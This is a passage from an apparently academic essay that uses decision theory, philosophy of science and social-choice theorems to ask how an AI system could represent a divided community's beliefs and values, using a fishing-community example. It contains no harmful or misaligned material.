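The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Susan Haack argue that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who asserts it. They were writing about knowledge in general, so applying their arguments to chatbots is a reconstruction. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian attacks the doctrine that there are many equally valid ways of knowing the world, of which science is only one. He also argues that the doctrine fails to protect the weak, because if each side has its own standards, the oppressed can't criticise the powerful any more than the powerful can criticise the oppressed.

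Haack named the "passes for" fallacy. What passes for knowledge is sometimes only what powerful people wanted others to believe. The fallacy is to conclude from this that there is no real knowledge and that calling something "true" is only a way of exercising power.

If Boghossian and Haack are right, developers should not give a source more weight for political reasons alone. Their argument is weaker against most of the writers on the other side, since Haraway and Harding also reject relativism, and some groups can be better placed to discover certain truths only if there are truths to discover.

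Under this argument, it still matters who is speaking. A chatbot can't count cod itself, so it depends almost entirely on what other people report. To weigh those reports, it has to consider who made them, how they know, and whether they have a reason to mislead. The dispute about the cod has an answer that power doesn't determine, so in principle truth can be separated from politics. But the existence of an answer doesn't give anyone a way to find it or to get everyone to accept it.

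### The charge of conflation

These arguments can be used against anyone who defines "aligned" to include social justice or respect for marginalised knowledge. The charge is that they are building a contested political programme into the definition of a technical property. People who reject the programme then appear to oppose alignment and, because alignment is closely associated with safety, to oppose safety too. Someone can make this charge without thinking the programme is wrong, because the complaint is that its supporters should argue for it instead of including it in a definition.

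Christiano made a related charge soon after the release of ChatGPT. He worried that people frustrated by very cautious chatbots would come to associate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Efforts to prevent AI from killing everyone could then suffer from "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies". He thought solving the technical problem would let developers decide whether their systems discuss current politics or generate sexual content. Developers could choose differently, customers could pick the systems they liked, and legislators could set limits. As an alignment researcher, he didn't consider it his business to push for or against any of those decisions.

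One commenter complained that alignment had already turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness.

His target was corporate policy, and he didn't discuss standpoint theory or decolonial thought, so extending the charge to them is a reconstruction. It applies well to the rejected forum post that made anti-racism a condition of alignment, but it mostly doesn't apply to Fazelpour and Fleisher, who argue for wider participation on grounds of accuracy. Peter and Devlin even use "aligned" much as Christiano does. They say that a chatbot that demeans one group is aligned with other people, and they object to who those people are.

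Some commenters thought a backlash against alignment itself could be reasonable. One argued that if training costs leave only a few developers, the ability to control AI systems could concentrate power in their hands. Even if competition kept their profits low, they could teach their systems the same ideology and gain unprecedented cultural power. Christiano replied that people who dislike how AI empowers their political opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody can control AI. He also found it implausible that a technique could make AI serve humanity's overall values but not those of a subset of humanity. In a written reply, Casper accepted the worry about a backlash but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term uses of AI.

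People might also oppose alignment because they believe that AI systems seek the truth by default and that developers use alignment to interfere with this. Christiano doubted that the default was so good, and noted that developers have cruder ways to change a system's behaviour. If he is right, a community could not get neutral facts simply by using a model that nobody had aligned.

Another commenter wanted OpenAI to state prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters it had chosen, so that frustrated users would blame the company rather than the idea of steering a model. Peter and Devlin could support the same notice for nearly the opposite reason, because it would show users whose judgements the company had chosen.

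The charge of confusing alignment with political aims also applies to narrow definitions. Someone who uses "safety" only for the risk of human extinction implies that a biased system isn't a safety problem for the people it harms. Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't specify who should control AI, but his view that developers, customers and legislators should make the decisions is political, even if many people share it.

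### Inductive risk

A more serious difficulty for separation comes from the philosophy of science and doesn't depend on any claim about oppression. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

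Rudner thought earlier arguments for the role of values in science were too weak. One was that scientists choose their problems partly for ethical reasons, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Deciding when to accept a hypothesis, however, is part of the scientific method itself. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

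A chatbot faces the same risk whenever it states something as a fact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c_f the cost of asserting it if it is false, and c_s the cost of staying silent if it is true. The expected cost of asserting the claim is (1 − p) × c_f, and the expected cost of silence is p × c_s. Asserting it is better when

(1 − p) × c_f < p × c_s, that is, when p > c_f / (c_f + c_s).

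Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating, and the probability that it is thick enough is 0.8. If false reassurance has a loss of 9, because the skater might drown, and silence has a loss of 1, because the skater would miss an afternoon's skating, the threshold for saying yes is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The chatbot should not say yes, because that would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for silence. If the water is shallow and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the chatbot can say yes on the same evidence.

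Developers can't draw up one list of established facts that suits every community. Whether a claim is well enough established to assert depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be, and that differs between communities. A company that uses one standard of evidence for everyone imposes its own view of those consequences on all its users.

This argument doesn't undermine intent alignment, because a chatbot that is trying to do what a community wants will try to weigh the harm of errors as that community does. The argument also shows only that values affect which claims to assert, not that they should affect how probable a claim is judged to be or which sources to trust when estimating that probability.

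In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make before they have a probability. She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while classifying it as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen. Before they arrived at 30%, the scientists who surveyed the bay might similarly have had to decide whether a faint sonar echo was a cod.

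Douglas also held that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are not themselves a reason to think a claim is true. A developer who followed her rule could require stronger evidence before letting a chatbot dismiss a poor community's reports of pollution, because the community would suffer most from a mistake. The developer could not treat the community's poverty as evidence that the reports were true.

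### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgements if their job is to accept and reject hypotheses. He concluded that their job is instead to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to decide what to do.

Jeffrey's main reason was that the harm done by wrongly accepting a hypothesis depends on how it is used. We might be confident enough that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus to give it to monkeys, but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. A scientific law is relevant to so many decisions that he thought it meaningless to speak of the harm of accepting it by mistake. The same is true of many of a chatbot's claims, since people with very different things at stake ask it the same questions.

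The fishing community shows why Jeffrey's distinction is useful. Closing the season needlessly means a loss of 10, and failing to close before a collapse means an extra loss of 40, so the formula gives the same 20% threshold for closing as before. The survey puts the chance of a collapse at 30%, so the community should close the season even though a collapse probably won't happen. But it would be absurd for a chatbot to say on that basis that the stock will collapse. If it reports the 30% instead, members can see that a collapse is unlikely but still likely enough to justify closing.

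Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Still, anyone who reports a probability has to decide when to stop checking it, and that decision should depend partly on how harmful a wrong figure would be.

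There may also be no justified probability to report. Jeffrey acknowledged that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there often wasn't one. Abraham Wald proposed instead choosing the rule with the least bad worst case, which Jeffrey described as extremely pessimistic. Jeffrey didn't claim his own proposal was fully satisfactory.

A chatbot that reports a probability must still decide whose probability to report, and this is the main problem for a community choosing between sources. If it gives only the 30%, it relies on the survey just as much as if it had recommended closing. It could give both estimates, but the members would then have to choose between them, and some may have asked the chatbot because they didn't know how. Jeffrey's proposal lets the community apply its own values to an estimate, but the community still needs a source for that estimate.

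### Who would judge whether an AI is truthful

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) consider how a society could hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. They treat this as a separate research problem from alignment, though they expect progress on each to help with the other. They also distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means asserting only what one believes. They prefer a standard of truthfulness partly because it is unclear what an AI believes, and partly because training that rewards both honesty and a particular false statement could lead a system to believe that statement.

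No system can avoid every falsehood, so "Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a current AI system should have been able to recognise as such. Under this standard, what counts as unacceptable should depend on the context and change as AI improves. The standard therefore allows for inductive risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

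Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution for this work. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would judge statements that people challenged afterwards. Either could be part of a company, a government body or an independent organisation. They could also be decentralised, like Wikipedia or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen.

A system could state either view on questions that the evaluators cannot settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, if it expressed enough uncertainty. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Giving a probability would not always be enough, because the system could be overconfident in the probability itself. One example is an AI that claims to have considered all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist.

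The fishing community's chatbot could therefore give either estimate with a suitable caveat. This would be fair to both sides but wouldn't tell the community whether to close the season. Evans and colleagues mainly count a question as straightforward to settle if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who thoroughly investigate it. The fishers and the scientists might disagree about whether twenty years of fishing in the bay counts as a thorough investigation.

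Evans and colleagues take seriously the possibility that political interests could capture the evaluators. In a politicised field, someone might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, who would then make biased judgements. Later adjudicators might follow those precedents, or rely on AI systems that the same institution had already judged truthful, so the original bias could last a long time. Restrictions on AI speech could also spread to human speech, for instance if people came to expect each other's AI assistants to confirm everything they said.

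Many powerful people would have reasons to interfere with what a trusted AI says. A governing party might want to hide a scandal, and some companies in the 1950s would not have wanted the AI to say that smoking causes cancer. An accurate statement can also damage trust in the institution that makes it. Evans and colleagues cite Fox News, which lost the trust of some Trump supporters when it called the 2020 election for Biden. They suggest several standards for truthfulness, including a strict one for systems that mostly avoid controversial statements.

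Many of the benefits people hope to get from AI don't depend on settling controversial questions. An AI can help look for a cure for cancer without deciding whether any religion is true. Avoiding controversy would be harder if people wanted the same systems to counter propaganda.

To reduce the risk of capture, Evans and colleagues recommend that adjudicators base their judgements on evidence rather than precedent, and revise them when new evidence appears. They also suggest having more than one evaluating body, which would make it harder for anyone to control all the judgements but easier for some group to capture at least one body. Decentralised evaluation might be harder to capture because it relies on many people in different places.

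They would also let AI systems make almost any claim with an appropriate caveat, even one that the adjudicators would probably consider false. If the ministry controlled the adjudicators for fish stocks, the chatbot could still report the fishers' 10%. But every reader would learn from the caveat that the official body disagreed, and many would probably go by the official figure.

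## What decision theory proves about separating beliefs from values

The fishery calculations kept probabilities and values separate, so anyone could change one without changing the other. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, starts from the same separation. A rational person assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and a utility to every outcome, which is a number for how much they value it. They choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

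An AI system that serves people has to work in the opposite direction, inferring what they believe and what they want from what they choose or which of two answers they prefer. If it serves a group, it also has to combine the members' beliefs and values. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about both tasks, and several of the theorems are discouraging.

### One person's choices

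Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and u(s, x) the utility of outcome x in that state. An option's expected utility is the sum over all states of

p(s) × u(s, x).

We can choose any positive number λ(s) for each state, then replace p(s) with p(s) × λ(s) / Z, where Z makes the new probabilities add up to one, and u(s, x) with u(s, x) / λ(s). The λs cancel in every product, so each option's total is the old total divided by Z. The options stay in the same order, so someone with these new beliefs and values would make the same choices as before. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin describes this as the classic difficulty for theories that let utilities depend on the state.

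Two parents with different beliefs and values can make the same choices. Suppose a treatment costs 10 and would protect a child from a possible harm. Mira thinks the harm has a 50% chance of happening and counts it as a loss of 15. Tom thinks it has a 5% chance and counts it as a loss of 150. Each expects to lose 7.5 without the treatment, so both refuse to pay 10. Changing the price wouldn't tell them apart, because both would accept the treatment at any price below 7.5 and refuse it at any price above that.

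Suppose a chatbot has good evidence that the true risk is 50%. Mira's expected loss is still 7.5, so she is right to refuse. Tom's is 75, so the chatbot should advise him to accept. If it has only seen the two refusals, it can't know which advice to give.

A system that did what each parent would have done wouldn't face this problem, since it would need only the 7.5. It has to separate a parent's beliefs from their values once it relies on better evidence than the parent has. The problem is therefore most serious for the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they were informed.

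A bet can show how likely Tom thinks the harm is only if money is worth the same to him whether or not it happens. In that case, Mira should pay up to 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the harm happens, and Tom up to 0.05. But suppose money would be worth ten times as much to Tom if the child were harmed, because he would have to pay for care, and about half as much otherwise. Then he would also pay up to 0.50. (The formula gives these values when λ is 0.1 if the harm happens and 1.9 if it doesn't.) The chatbot should still advise Tom to accept the treatment, because at a true risk of 50% he would lose about 53 on this scale by accepting it and avoid losing 75.

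Economists usually assume that money is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives an example where this assumption fails. A woman whose husband is paralysed by a nerve disease privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery reflect both her beliefs and how much she would value the winnings. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms are the standard foundation for expected utility, wrote to a colleague that the problem was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

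Tsakas proposes betting on something in which the woman has no stake. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets on the pill reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose the bets show that she would think the placebo 25% likely if he recovered and 56.25% likely if he didn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these figures must average to the 50% she was told, so she must give recovery a 20% chance overall. She therefore gives a 25% × 20% = 5% chance that he gets the placebo and recovers. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must think he has a 10% chance of recovering on it. A placebo does nothing, so this is also her original belief about his chance of recovery.

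Tsakas accepts that his method also depends on an untestable assumption, namely that she doesn't care about the pill itself. Its advantage is that a researcher can look at the situation before choosing a bet for which the assumption is believable.

A chatbot could also ask Tom how likely he thinks the harm is, and his answer would probably distinguish him from Mira. Some economists distrust such answers. Mongin reports that Jacques Drèze considered what people say unreliable in principle and rejected a rival theory for depending on it. That seems too strict for a system that talks to people all day. The theorem applies only when the evidence consists of choices alone, but that is true of much of the data developers use to train chatbots.

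### Learning what people want by watching them

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a score that the behaviour would maximise. Engineers use it when they can't write down what they want, such as considerate driving from a robot. Economists developed a closely related method to study consumers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews both fields and finds that they share an identification problem, in which many combinations of rewards and beliefs explain the same behaviour.

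Part of the problem is that a person's behaviour provides too little data to identify their beliefs and values. In a world with S states and A actions, that behaviour consists of S × (A − 1) separate probabilities. Rawat and Rust count 1 + S × (A − 1) + S² × A unknowns in the person's rewards, beliefs and patience. With ten states and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and 10 probabilities.

Even when an observer knows a person's beliefs, the person's choices don't fully reveal what they want. Suppose a traveller gets a secret bonus for entering each town and loses it, adjusted for delay, when they leave. The bonuses cancel out along any route, so the traveller goes where they would have gone anyway, and an observer can't tell whether the bonuses are part of what the traveller wants. But the bonuses cancel only as long as each road leads where it used to. If the roads change, a system that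 wrongly treated the bonuses as part of what the traveller wants may predict the wrong route. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city, performs well there, and then fails in the countryside.

Researchers get around the problem by making assumptions, most commonly rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An algorithm that assumed this about Tom, and was given the true risk of 50%, would infer from his refusal that he counts the harm as a loss of less than 20. It would then advise him to refuse and present this advice as respecting his values. Some newer algorithms don't estimate anyone's beliefs and learn directly from records of what happened after each action. Rawat and Rust point out that these algorithms still implicitly assume rational expectations.

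One application learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Its researchers know of no larger published application. The assumption may do little harm in everyday driving. A driver who avoids a bridge might dislike bridges or wrongly believe that this one is always jammed, but drivers find out about jams fairly quickly. But parents deciding on a treatment may never find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

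Researchers can also assume that they know the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win, and used their serves to infer how they thought serving in each direction affected their chances. The researchers attributed the players' poor choices to mistaken beliefs. This approach suits tennis because nobody disputes what the players want. Advising a community is harder because its values and beliefs may both be in doubt.

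Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer a person's beliefs and preferences together. Their program is given the route that a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets to find lunch. It considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, their weakness for temptation and how randomly they act, and calculates how probable each is given the route. In one case, the person takes a long way round to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the direct route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If the program starts with a high probability that the person thought the noodle shop was open, it infers that they like noodles. If the person knew it was closed,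 the route gives no evidence about whether they like noodles.

The researchers asked 40 people to explain the same route, and the program's three most probable kinds of explanation matched the three that people gave most often. In another test, the simulated person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, so a simple count of choices would have favoured doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human judges thought the same.

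These results show that a program can make roughly the guesses that people make, but not that those guesses are right, and the researchers wanted a better standard than human judgement. The program's answer also depends partly on its starting assumptions about what people are likely to want and believe. If a system's designers don't share a community's picture of the world, their assumptions about what its members probably believe could mislead the system about what those members value.

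In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not, in general, enough to work out what they want. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

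### Why groups have it worse

Combining values is comparatively easy when everyone has the same beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's members agree on all probabilities, and the group respects their unanimous judgements, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, though the group still has to choose the weights.

Most real groups disagree about facts as well. A natural plan is to handle the two disagreements separately, perhaps by asking experts for the probabilities and everyone for the values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, examined this plan under four conditions:

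- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none, as the members themselves judge it (a version of the Pareto condition).

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs can meet all four conditions. Under such a rule, the group adopts one member's probabilities whatever anyone else thinks, so that member has epistemic authority on every subject.

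A duel helps to show why. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use one with slightly different numbers. Hugo and Felix have quarrelled. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −2 and not fighting 0, and each is 90% sure that he would win. Each man's expected utility from fighting is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7,

so both want to fight, and the Pareto condition obliges the group to agree. But whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −2. The total is −1 in either case, so it is −1 under any single belief about who will win.

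Giving one man's interests more weight doesn't rescue an even compromise. If the group puts the chance that Hugo wins at 50%, the duel has a value of −0.5 however it weights the two men. To approve the fight, it has to lean towards one man's beliefs, and how far it must lean depends on how bad losing is. Call the loss L and the group's probability that Hugo wins q. Even if the group ignored Felix's interests altogether, it would approve only when

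q > L / (1 + L).

q has to be above 67% when L is 2 and above 89% when L is 8. At L = 8, both men still want to fight, with an expected utility of 0.1 each. As L approaches 9, where they would no longer want to fight, the threshold for q approaches Hugo's own 90%.

The group can't adjust q to suit L, because its beliefs may not depend on the members' values. It needs one figure that works for every loss. Unless it adopts a figure more extreme than either man's, it can only take Hugo's 90% or, if it leans the other way, Felix's 10%. (This is an illustration, not a proof of the general theorem.)

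Mongin's 1995 results show similar failures in groups that aren't required to combine beliefs and values separately, which suggests that the separation doesn't cause the failure in the theorem. Mongin assumed only that the members and the group all obey Savage's axioms, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. With weaker forms of the Pareto condition, one member again becomes a dictator. With the strong form, under which the group must prefer an option if one member prefers it and none objects, no group preference meets these conditions unless the members share the same probabilities or the same utilities. Mongin notes that the results also depend on technical assumptions and have exceptions when those are relaxed.

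Mongin tried to avoid the conflict by using the ambiguity that made Tom and Mira indistinguishable. If a group may value the same outcome differently in different states, the conflict disappears. The group could add up its members' own expected utilities, which gives the duel a value of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. It then approves the duel, as both men wish, but nobody can say what it believes about who will win. When Mongin added axioms that give everyone definite probabilities again, versions of the impossibility came back, though only under stronger technical assumptions.

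A community that wants a chatbot to have one account of the facts and one set of values therefore has to choose between letting one member dictate and allowing the chatbot to go against something every member prefers.

### When unanimity doesn't count

Gilboa and colleagues argue that going against a unanimous preference is sometimes reasonable. Hugo and Felix agree to fight a duel only because they disagree about who will win. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and Gilboa and colleagues see no compelling reason for a group to respect it. They claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

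In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) describes a hypothetical state whose citizens all want it to leave a union, but for opposite reasons. Some want the state to be open to the world and think independence would open it, while others want it to be isolated and think independence would isolate it. A chatbot that recommended leaving because everyone was in favour would disappoint one side or the other.

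Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to lotteries, their term for options where all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. So the group can combine beliefs and values separately. In the duel, equal weights put each man's chance of winning at 50% and the total utility at −1, so the group rejects the fight.

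A condition about events on which everyone agrees can determine what a group believes when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. All the members are indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also consider the event 50% likely. Gilboa and colleagues then assume that people can divide the possible states as finely as they like, and show geometrically that the group's probability for any event must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

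They hoped their result would also have some political influence. If nobody could combine a society's preferences, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it.

A community that wants to use this solution would still have to choose the weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them, and the weight on a member's probabilities measures that member's epistemic authority. The theorem allows the community to weight everyone equally, give the scientists nearly all the weight, or give all of it to one person. Gilboa and colleagues note that a group needs further conditions to rule out dictators, or even negative weights.

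The community also has to recognise which of its agreements are spurious, which requires knowing each member's beliefs and desires separately. Choices alone don't reveal these, as the example of the two parents showed. Two men who agree to fight because each expects to win make the same choice as two men who agree to fight because they enjoy it.

### Keeping up with the evidence

One of the two faults Dietrich finds in averaging beliefs is that agreement about probabilities can be spurious. Two people may agree that there is a 30% chance that food will run out, one because she expects a storm and the other because he expects a strike. Gilboa and colleagues' condition would still require the group to respect preferences that depend on this 30% estimate.

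The other fault appears when the group learns something. A rational person revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, ruling out the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. Dietrich shows with another duel that averaging doesn't fit this rule. Hugo wins if he is stronger, and Felix wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. Hugo gives these three states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and Felix gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Both give winning a utility of 1. Hugo dreads losing and gives it −5, while Felix doesn't mind dying and gives losing 0. Averaging their utilities makes a win for Hugo worth 0.5 to the group and a win for Felix worth −2.

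Then everyone learns that Felix doesn't have a better weapon. The group could average the men's old beliefs and then update that average, or let each man update and then average the results. With an ordinary average, the order of these steps changes the decision. Dietrich's alternative is a geometric mean, which for two people multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one.

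| How the group combines beliefs | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Hugo wins: 83%. Value of duel: 0.08 | Hugo wins: 72%. Value of duel: −0.19 |
| Geometric mean | Hugo wins: 80%. Value of duel: 0.01 | Hugo wins: 80%. Value of duel: 0.01 |

A group that uses ordinary averages may approve or reject the duel depending on whether it averages before or after it learns a piece of news. It can't make stable plans, and someone could exploit it by delaying the news. Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states, the only fully rational rules average values in the ordinary way and beliefs geometrically. His proof assumes that the group responds smoothly to its members' views and respects their unanimity when they agree on the probabilities of all events.

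His rule also keeps beliefs and values separate, which supports the idea that the separation makes sense in theory. But it too needs weights, and it gives dogmatists a great deal of power. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, if any member with a positive weight gives a state zero probability, the group must too. An ordinary average would only lower the state's probability, so the choice of average affects who has epistemic authority.

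### What preference training combines

Preference training usually doesn't separate beliefs from values, because a reward model's single score for each answer reflects both. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats preference training as a kind of election. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual method ranks answers as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. An answer scores higher the more often a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

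The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding several paraphrases of one answer to the comparisons can also change the scores of the others. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the model, which results in a different voting rule that ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. More generally, Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really disagree, the method chooses among their views, and developers often mistake this choice for the removal of noise.

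Neither voting rule accounts for why a rater prefers an answer. If Hugo and Felix were the raters, both would mark "fight" as better than "don't fight", and the reward model would give it the higher score. A chatbot trained this way can therefore learn spurious agreements, and its developers couldn't detect them from the labels. They would have to ask the raters for their reasons, which Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend on other grounds.

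### Letting the evidence settle the bet

An AI system can also act for a group without using a group belief. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine that acts for several people, its principals, who disagree about both facts and values. They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal when each principal judges by their own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another.

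In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects

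0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer this policy. In effect, they have made a bet.

A robot that adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights can't carry out the policy that gives both of them 27. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine has to evaluate each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and multiply each principal's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If their beliefs were the same, the weights would keep their original ratio and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

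The approach is attractive for a divided community because nobody has to decide in advance whether the fishers or the scientists are right; those who predict better will gain influence. Critch and Russell hope that such arrangements could even persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

But Bob's interests now count for a ninth as much as Alice's, and after another observation like the first they would count for an eighty-first. A wise adviser might listen less to someone whose predictions keep failing, but few people would think his children should eat less as a result. Critch and Russell acknowledge a related practical problem, that the principals have to remain willing to honour the arrangement after losing their bets.

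The machine would also let Hugo and Felix fight if they started with equal weights. Based on his own beliefs, each man expects to gain, and Critch and Russell count that as a reason to allow the fight. Gilboa and colleagues don't think it is a good reason. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether a group should respect agreements that exist only because people disagree about the facts.

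### Who chooses the observations

Critch and Russell assume that the principals agree on what the machine can observe, but whoever designs it has to choose its sensors. Suppose Alice and Bob also disagree about the filling, and Bob is 90% sure of the right one while Alice gives it a 10% chance. A robot that sees only the colour gives the whole cake to Alice. One that checks only the filling gives it all to Bob. One that checks both gives them equal weights again and cuts the cake in half. A designer who already knew the colour and the filling could decide who gets the cake by choosing what the robot looks at, and the robot would still follow the rule perfectly.

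In the fishing community, the same question would arise about whether the system reads the survey, the logbooks or both. The theory allows people to disagree about how reliable a source is. If the fishers expected the survey to find few cod because its boats sample the wrong places, a low count wouldn't surprise them, and they would lose little or no weight because of it. But they have no such protection if the system never uses data from the places where they expect the cod to be.

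Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. They suggest that future work should help principals share information before the machine starts. If the scientists and the fishers showed each other their evidence, they might not need to bet.

### Probabilities and fairness

All these theorems assume that people have a definite probability for every relevant event, but many people have none for the collapse of a fish stock. The theorems about forming a single group belief also assume that the members recognise the same list of possible states. A community in which some people talk about tonnes of cod and others about the goodwill of the bay would have to agree on a list before anyone could average their probabilities. Some writers who want alignment to include neglected knowledge worry about this step, because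 whoever draws up the list decides which beliefs the group can take into account. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, each principal can have a separate list of states, as long as they all accept the same list of things that the machine might do and observe.

The theorems also don't explain how the members formed their beliefs. If the fishers predicted badly because the ministry had kept its data from them, Critch and Russell's rule would reduce their weight just as much as if they had been careless. It would also give no weight to anyone the designer hadn't included as a principal, even if the decision affected them.

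A Pareto-optimal arrangement can also be unfair. A robot that gives every cake to Alice, whatever its colour, is Pareto-optimal because any change that helped Bob would leave her with less.

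## Training experiments on truthfulness and political lean

Decision theory can treat beliefs and values separately. Researchers can test whether a trained language model does the same by changing one thing about the model and measuring what else changes. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers trained models only to recognise true statements, then measured the models' political lean.

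### Training for truth

Shibani Santurkar and others found that pretrained models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. Developers often train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which of these aims, if any, caused the shift. To explain it, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) isolated truthfulness in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, whose scores are easy to compare.

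The researchers took pretrained models of three sizes from the open Pythia family and trained them to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw false answers from language models, FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. The fourth contains 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. The researchers trained each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

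To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy waste taxpayers' money. Another pair contrasts support for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with the view that marriage should only be between a man and a woman.

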